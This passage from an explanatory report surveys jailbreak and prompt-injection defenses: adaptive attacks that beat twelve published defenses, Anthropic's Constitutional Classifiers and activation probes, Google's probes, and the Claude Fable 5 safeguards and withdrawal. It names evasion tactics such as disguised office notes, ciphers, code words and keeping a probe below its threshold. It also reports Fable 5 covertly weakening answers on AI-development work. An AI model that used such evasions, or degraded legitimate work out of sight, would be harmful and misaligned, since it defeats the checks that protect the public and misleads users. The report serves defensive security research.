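- the owner of the target systems has agreed to the test, including which systems it covers and when;
- each action stays within that agreement.

A vetted access program, which gives approved users fewer restrictions, can handle the first two checks. But criminals can steal an approved user's access. Anthropic describes one group that took a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Those requests would have appeared to come from the key's owner.

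Even a genuine professional record doesn't prove good intentions. One attacker in the same report claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies through HackerOne, a platform that pays people for reporting security flaws. He had also broken into both companies and extorted them.

The target's consent is much stronger evidence, because it separates a security test from a break-in. A company could prove that it controls certain systems, then sign a permission naming those systems, the testing firm and the dates. Ordinary software could verify the signature without relying on the model to judge anyone's honesty. To pass this check, GTG-1002 would have needed signed permission from the organizations it was spying on.

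Enforcing that permission is harder. The developer's software could check the target named in each tool call against the signed list, but GTG-1002 ran its own tool servers. The group could have had Claude name an approved system in the call while the server sent the traffic to a victim. To prevent this, the developer would have to host the tools itself or control the network connection at a point the user can't change. Many honest testing firms would probably object, because they have their own tools and their clients expect confidentiality.

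## Twelve published defenses tested by adaptive attackers

GTG-1002's operators chose a cover story that suited the model they were attacking. Researchers often test a defense with a fixed list of known attacks instead of letting the attacker adapt like this, and report the share that succeed as the defense's attack success rate. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defenses. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. USENIX Security, a major academic security conference, later accepted Nasr and colleagues' paper.

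### What a fixed list of attacks measures

A fixed list contains attacks that worked on an earlier model. The designers of a new defense can read the list and often train on similar attacks, so the defense may only recognize those examples. An attacker can then get past the defense by rewriting them. Some designers also run GCG or another automated attack, but usually without adapting it to the new defense.

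Newer models may also resist every attack on the list without a defense. On AgentDojo, a benchmark also used for AgentCap, a standard planted instruction never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, so even a defense that did nothing would have scored a perfect 0% attack success rate. When Nasr and colleagues used a program to search for better wording, the attack succeeded in 75% of the undefended scenarios.

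A test covers only the attacks that somebody tries, so its result is a lower limit:

success of the best attack tried ≤ success of the best attack that exists

A defender needs to know the number on the right. Stronger testing raises the number on the left, but the test doesn't show how large the remaining gap is.

### How the researchers attacked

Nasr and colleagues followed an old rule in cryptography and assumed that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Each of their four attack methods scored its attempts and used the scores to improve the next ones.

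- **Gradient search.** They ran GCG against one of the defenses.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The attacking model had no safety training and received the methodology section of the paper that described the defense.
- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt. The organizers did not tell them which challenges included a defense.

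Human attackers did best. In 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The most successful individual reached 75%, so much of the advantage came from having many people try.

### Two defenses against jailbreaks

The twelve defenses use four approaches: defensive prompts, training, filters, and checks that depend on a secret. Only two of the defenses mainly target jailbreaks. The researchers tested both on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

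Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds text to the prompt that makes the model more likely to refuse. The text comes from a gradient search similar to the one GCG uses to find a suffix with the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning got past RPO on 98% of requests, and GCG got past it on 96%. One successful attack presented the request as material for a novel.

Circuit Breakers, the training method that Crescendo had already beaten over several messages, did no better. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every request without a long conversation.

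### Ten defenses against prompt injection

The researchers tested eight of the other ten defenses on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. Seven of the eight can be added to any model:

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
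| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

**Defensive prompts.** Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attack's lowest success rate against Spotlighting was 1%, on a model that developers had already trained to resist such attacks. Without Spotlighting, the attack succeeded 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either kind of attack.

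**Training.** That model was MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the evolutionary search raised it to 96%. StruQ trains a model to treat one marked section of the prompt as data and ignore any instructions in it. In its test, an attack succeeds if the model prints a set phrase instead of doing its task. StruQ had reported success rates near zero, but reinforcement learning succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating the developer's instructions.

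**Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary filter. The attacker saw each filter's confidence score after every try, which real attackers often can't see. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes about a step required before the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many real office notes. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it in place, which few operators could accept.

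**Checks that depend on a secret.** MELON runs each task twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with one to summarize what the tools returned. If the bank's customer asks the assistant to check an invoice and both runs try to make the same payment, the instruction probably came from the invoice, because a summary doesn't require a payment.

The tests of MELON also give some idea of how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON. With the paper and the code, it succeeded in 95%, by finding text that caused the harmful action only in the real run.

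Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. Attacks generated with reinforcement learning evaded it every time and redirected the main model to a different task, such as spotting spam instead of judging a text's tone. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. This accuracy figure isn't comparable with the success rates in the table.

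### What the rates leave open

These results are strong evidence that none of the twelve defenses is a guarantee, since a single working attack refutes a guarantee. They are much weaker evidence about how the defenses rank, because the benchmarks differed and the researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each defense.

Some defenses may also have helped more than the headline result suggests. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat this model too, but they didn't test that. They also report high variation between runs, so the reduction could be partly due to chance.

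The researchers deliberately ignored how many resources an attacker would need, but when the search succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries was between 14 and 46, depending on the defense. An attacker could easily make that many. Seeing the result of each try is harder, because a stranger who hides text in an invoice usually can't watch what the customer's assistant does with it. However, a dishonest plumber with an account at the same bank could send invoices to himself until one worked.

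Those practice runs might expose him, because a bank could count blocked attempts and review his account. The attackers in the study faced no penalty for failed attempts, and the study doesn't measure how often such monitoring would catch him.

The human contest also shows that a defense that eventually fails can still stop most attempts. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. But in another scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% without a defense to 23.8% with PromptGuard. This difference may reflect who took part in each challenge, and the filter probably didn't help the attackers.

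The study was designed to test defenses one at a time, but some of its tests combined two. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign alone, 84% when the researchers added MELON, and 64% when they added PIGuard instead. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. The researchers hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. Five defenses that relied on a model to protect itself each failed within 300 rounds when used alone. A combination of such defenses lasted 500 rounds and leaked only fragments. Layers can therefore make an attack much harder even when an attacker can beat each one separately.

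### Tests in 2026

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, compared an attacker's first message with 15 rounds of adaptation, using the same scenarios, attackers and defending models. The success rate was at most 1% for the first message and between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds. Some of that increase would come from having 15 tries, even if the attacker learned nothing from the earlier ones.

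*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the twelve defenses on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most effective attack on each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. This gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 scenarios they had selected as vulnerable and the fixed attacks on 420. The adaptive figure is still far below 90%, so the size of the original effect depends on the models and attacks.

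He et al. argue that the older defenses fail because they check whether a text looks like an attack, and an attacker can change its appearance without changing its purpose. Their method, RETA, trains the model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against RETA. That is promising, but RETA's designers ran the tests, and the twelve earlier defenses also looked good until other people attacked them.

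*AttriGuard* (2026) similarly checks whether the user's request or outside text caused a tool call. It reports that the few successful attacks in its adaptive tests were ambiguous cases in which the attacker's goal overlapped with the user's. The plumber who inflates his bill would also be hard to catch, because the customer did ask the assistant to pay him.

Training against adaptive attackers also has mixed results. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacking model against each defended model. Attacks on undefended models succeeded nearly every time. The paper's method usually made attacks succeed less often, but neither it nor the rival method made Gemma-4-E4B, one of the five models, robust.

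A failed attack can be misleading too. In *RAISED* (2026), an adaptive attack never succeeded against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* does not count these failures as evidence of robustness, which is a more careful interpretation than many defense papers offer.

Newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones, but stronger attackers can still beat them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 cooperating agents search for text that would make a model call an irrelevant tool. They chose harmless goals to test whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source even when it has no harm to recognize. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios when the attackers had up to 320 tries at each. The three open-weight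 models each resisted in one scenario.

Gemini 4 Argon withstood all or nearly all attacks from three weaker Gemini models, which had 150 tries per scenario. When another copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios. The defending model and the scenarios were the same, so a defense's measured results can get worse just because someone releases a better attacking model.

Google had turned off the defenses it runs outside the model for these tests, so the results don't describe its finished products. In a smaller test with those defenses on, attacks against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries.

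### A denial and a measured rate

The bank can check AgentCap's policy and code, and if both are correct, AgentCap will deny a higher transfer limit for every possible input. A test in which a filter blocked 99% of attacks shows only how that version of the filter handled those attacks.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defenses because of this difference. CaMeL fixes its plan before any model reads the planted text, so the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such defenses suit a limited set of tasks and recommend testing them on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

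Meta states that following its Agents Rule of Two, a framework that limits which powers one agent may combine, deterministically reduces the severity of security risks. The claim concerns how much damage a manipulated agent can do, and an attacker may still manipulate the agent often.

Structural defenses also need adaptive testing, because their policy or code may be wrong. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that most published numbers for these defenses also come from fixed attacks. They tested Progent, in which a model writes and updates the rules, with an attack that disguised the harmful action so that this model would permit it. On a small open model, the average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% with it under the new attack. Progent also reduced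 the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

This is weak evidence for Progent's strength. The researchers, who work for a security company, used one handwritten attack, and they suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They leave open whether an attacker could reach his goal using only permitted actions, as in the case of the plumber's inflated bill.

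A rule can also work as written and still protect less than its owner thinks. Deep and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the model's secret instructions. They counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks and concluded that application code must enforce security boundaries. But their scoring program, like the filter, looked for the secrets as exact text. A reply with a secret spelled backwards would probably have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak.

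## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering the whole exchange

A filter can search for the exact text of a password, but instructions for making a chemical weapon have no fixed wording. To block them, a filter has to judge what a text means, which requires a learned model. Anthropic built such a filter for its Claude models, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The filter is meant to keep people without scientific training from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

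The researchers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. Such a technique is much more useful than one lucky answer, because someone following a long technical process needs answers to many questions, and a novice can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### From written rules to training data

Anthropic starts with a constitution, which here means a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, gives the shorter example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

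A language model with no training to refuse then writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software discards any refusals, translates and paraphrases the examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless requests from a contractor and trains the classifiers on all of these examples.

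If a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand. A bank writing a list for its assistant could forbid messages that impersonate its fraud department and permit explanations of how such messages deceive people. A model would then write thousands of examples of each. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

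### Checking the prompt and the answer

The first version used two classifiers. An input classifier read the prompt, and an output classifier read the answer as Claude wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If p₁ is the estimate after the first token, p₂ after the second, and so on, its score after t tokens is

s_t = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t)

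The software stops the answer when the score crosses a threshold. It can't take back a decision to stop, so the score can only rise. Training begins with the separate estimates, which give a steadier signal, and gradually shifts to their maximum.

The output classifier helps against both GCG suffixes and role-play, because a weapon recipe is recognizable however the attacker got the model to write it. To get past this classifier, the attacker also has to make the model disguise the recipe. That usually takes extra instructions in the prompt, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for disguising the answer.

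The researchers tested the input and output classifiers on a sample of prompts from human attackers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The attack success rate was 14% with Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate is low because attackers had often reworded their questions until little of the harmful meaning remained. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of these prompts.

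When the output classifier stops an answer partway, the user still has the part he has already read. An automated test ran 10,000 jailbreak attempts against a later version, and in 1.17% of cases harmful information appeared before the classifier stopped the answer.

### The first human attackers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. A participant could earn up to $15,000 by getting Claude to answer ten forbidden questions with one technique. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's on a checklist of key information.

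None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The best attacker's reports together answered six.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Even a perfect classifier depends on ordinary code to block what it flags. One participant appeared to find a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in that code, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the exchange.

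Many of the best-scoring attacks exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others produced very long answers that matched the checklist because they contained so much text. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

They also estimated what partial success would be worth to someone carrying out a long process. In their simplified model, a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An unguarded model always gives full detail. For the guarded one, they assume full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, based on their best attacker. The average chance of completing a step is then

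0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 1 in 13, to 0.77⁵⁰, about 1 in 500,000. This difference assumes only one try per step. With three independent tries at each step, the chances become 99% and 54%. Three tries is too generous, because real tries take time and materials, and a novice may not notice that a step has failed. But the one-try calculation doesn't justify much confidence in a reduction of several orders of magnitude, and Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration.

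### A usable version and a public challenge

The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller model for the classifiers. They tested this version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. It rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

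A fixed set of prompts doesn't show what a persistent attacker can do, as Nasr and colleagues demonstrated with the twelve defenses they tested. Anthropic therefore opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week in February 2025 and offered prizes to anyone who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on them.

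For five days, nobody got past all eight questions. Four participants then succeeded, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a technique Anthropic considered borderline. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

The test conditions favored the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. Still, even if a universal jailbreak takes one person a week to find, that person can post it online for everyone else to use.

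### Reading both sides together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced many of the remaining failures to the input and output classifiers working separately. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and have the model reassemble them, so the input classifier might find nothing to block. An attacker could also have the model call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to the output classifier, which had not received the prompt.

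These disguises also make the model less competent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that use them. The attacker therefore gets worse advice, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The new design replaces both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then evaluates the answer in that context as the model writes it. An answer about "food flavorings" looks quite different alongside a prompt that defines the term. Microsoft's engineers made a similar change to defend against Crescendo by giving their detectors the whole prior conversation.

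One attacker still found a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Attackers found four for the older design, taking an average of 27 hours for each. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a classifier that needs a lot of computation spends nearly all of it on harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm from the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can flag exchanges freely.

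In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that Claude computes anyway while it writes. If a_t is the list of activations at token t, taken from all the model's layers, the probe's score is

z_t = w · a_t + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. In use, they replace this with a running average, which is easier to compute.

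Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin identically and then one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the estimate for their shared opening toward 50%, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe can give the opening a low score and raise it only when the exchange turns harmful.

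Probes need very little compute. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software calls in an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the exchange as text. It then combines the two scores:

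z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the external classifier gives it −1, with positive scores indicating harm, the combined score is 1.2. The probe's strong positive score outweighs the classifier's weak negative one. But the classifier never reads the exchange if the probe's score stays below the threshold, so an attacker who can keep it there only has to evade the probe.

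### Why the probe and classifier work well together

Combining two detectors helps little if both miss the same attacks. To test for this overlap, Cunningham and colleagues used the probe, a small external classifier and an even smaller one to each rank about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers by how suspicious they were. The two external classifiers' rankings agreed more with each other than the probe's ranking did with the small classifier's. The researchers conclude that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do.

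This is plausible, since two external classifiers read the same words, while the probe uses the protected model's own activations. It also fits the practical result that adding the probe to the small classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while adding the smaller external classifier helped only modestly. A second detector adds less protection the more often it fails in the same cases as the first. The probe's errors may still partly overlap with the classifier's, though, and these attacks came from people who were not trying to beat this particular pair.

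Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But they can still be manipulated, since the GCG suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied suppressed a small model's refusal direction.

### Cost, refusals and vulnerabilities

Attackers tested all four designs by trying to get answers to eight weapons questions. A vulnerability in the table is a single attack that got answers to at least six of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

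| System | Added computing, with the old system as 100% | Refusals on real traffic | Vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

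Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of those the probe passed on.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that compares it with the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a small sample. In the newer study, the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. A rate of 0.05% is still very low. It would produce 500 refusals per million queries, even if every query were harmless.

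The improvement in security is harder to measure because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one. If the 14 vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest designs had been distributed at random across the queries to both, the newest would have had at most one about 15% of the time. The three newer designs combined had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. So reading both sides of the exchange together probably helps, but the data can't show that the final system is stronger than the two designs before it. The underlying Claude models, some of the questions and the prize rules also changed between tests.

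Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and the single vulnerability found got answers to at least six of the eight. They acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the prize program found universal jailbreaks for the design with two external classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

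### What the classifiers let through

These classifiers would not block a customer who asks a bank's assistant for a message impersonating the bank's fraud department. The chemical-weapons constitution lists "creating a phishing scam" as allowed content, along with building a bomb and creating a fake ID. The list trains the classifier to flag only chemical-weapons content, which leaves those other requests to Claude's safety training or other filters. A developer can write constitutions for more subjects, but each one adds false alarms.

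False alarms are a bigger problem when harmless and harmful requests resemble each other. A scientist working on a vaccine may need some of the same techniques as someone making a weapon. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Context can resolve some of these cases, but not when someone lying about their purpose writes the same words as an honest scientist.

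An attacker can also split a project into questions that are each acceptable, as the GTG-1002 hackers did and some participants in the 2025 tests tried. An exchange classifier checks each conversation separately, and even account review can't connect the questions if the attacker takes some of them to another company's model and combines the answers himself.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic designed the classifiers, chose the questions, paid the attackers and graded the answers. Outside reviewers examined *Constitutional Classifiers++* before it appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The results would be harder to reproduce, because Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of the original system for security reasons.

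The best independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. But finding them had become harder. An expert took about 10 minutes to jailbreak one system for biological questions, using a publicly known weakness, but needed over 7 hours and a new attack for another system released six months later. The report credits such progress to extra layers of defense, such as Constitutional Classifiers, but doesn't name the two systems.

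Protection was also uneven across subjects. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took about 5 hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that more capable models were hardly more resistant to jailbreaks, and he attributes the gains to the engineering companies had put into their defenses. The institute has worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, reporting attacks and helping to fix them.

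In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. It believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Willison noted that in June 2026, Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its newer Claude Mythos model.

### Similar systems at OpenAI and Google

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages for GPT-5. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a model that uses more compute then examines those that do. A topic filter may be harder to fool than one that looks for jailbreaks, because an attacker has to hide the whole subject. But it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as homework questions, to the second stage.

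Google has deployed probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which concerns cyberattacks and examines prompts but not answers. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, while one that used the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%.

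They compared this second probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier:

| Kind of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request for help with an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversation that escalates to an attack | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack rewritten as part of a story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
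| Ordinary coding request | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless question about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the least certain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. This result, from a different model and subject, supports Anthropic's two-stage design.

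The high miss rate for stories suggests that a filter misses more attacks when it checks only the prompt. Also checking the answers might catch many of these attacks, and Kramár and colleagues call this an important direction for future work. They also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The false alarms partly reflect a deliberate choice the researchers made when setting the probe's threshold. They treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack. Security professionals therefore had their harmless questions flagged nearly ten times as often as programmers did.

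## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn over a narrow jailbreak

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also set the model's filters to block many harmless questions about computer security so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Three days later, it withdrew the model from all users after Amazon researchers found a way past the filters and the US government responded with an export-control order. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter filter.

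Anthropic had released two products from one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release. It changed its mind because of the new safeguards, so a way around them mattered more than it would have on a weaker model.

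### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers that check what users ask and what the model writes. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
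| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, though some false alarms occur |

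Fraud without malware is outside the scope of these classifiers, as it was for the chemical-weapons ones.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score 70 or more. If it blocks everything from 70 up, a disguise that lowers scores by 5 points lets some harmful requests through. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same disguise lets through only requests that originally scored between 40 and 45, which are probably harmless. To get a harmful request through, the attacker would need a disguise that lowers its score by more than 30 points.

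These numbers are invented, but they follow Anthropic's reasoning that many jailbreaks unblock only a little and a wide margin can absorb them. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's. A margin helps less when a disguise makes a dangerous request look completely ordinary.

When a classifier blocked a request, the software notified the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less able model. This fallback made false alarms easier to tolerate because an honest user still got an answer. At launch, Anthropic estimated that fallbacks would occur in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

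In biology, the classifiers blocked almost every question at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, with much more detail about harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. Many of the earlier false alarms therefore probably came from a crude classifier and not from any real difficulty in telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

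Fable 5 had one restriction that users could not see at first. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that Fable 5 would quietly weaken answers to requests about developing advanced AI, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers accused the company of sabotaging their work, and within about a day it apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. Honest users need to know when they are getting a weakened answer, but attackers can also use a visible restriction to learn that their last attempt failed. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks used this kind of feedback to improve.

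Anthropic also monitored use of the model and required 30-day retention of customer data. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this rule caused real problems with customers, but says the company needs the data to study and respond to jailbreaks. Stored records can also reveal work split across many sessions, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

### The order of June 12

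The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Effective immediately, it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

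According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities but didn't explain the specific concern, and the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic mentioned the flaws, which it called minor and previously known, but it didn't mention the exploit code until its June 30 account.

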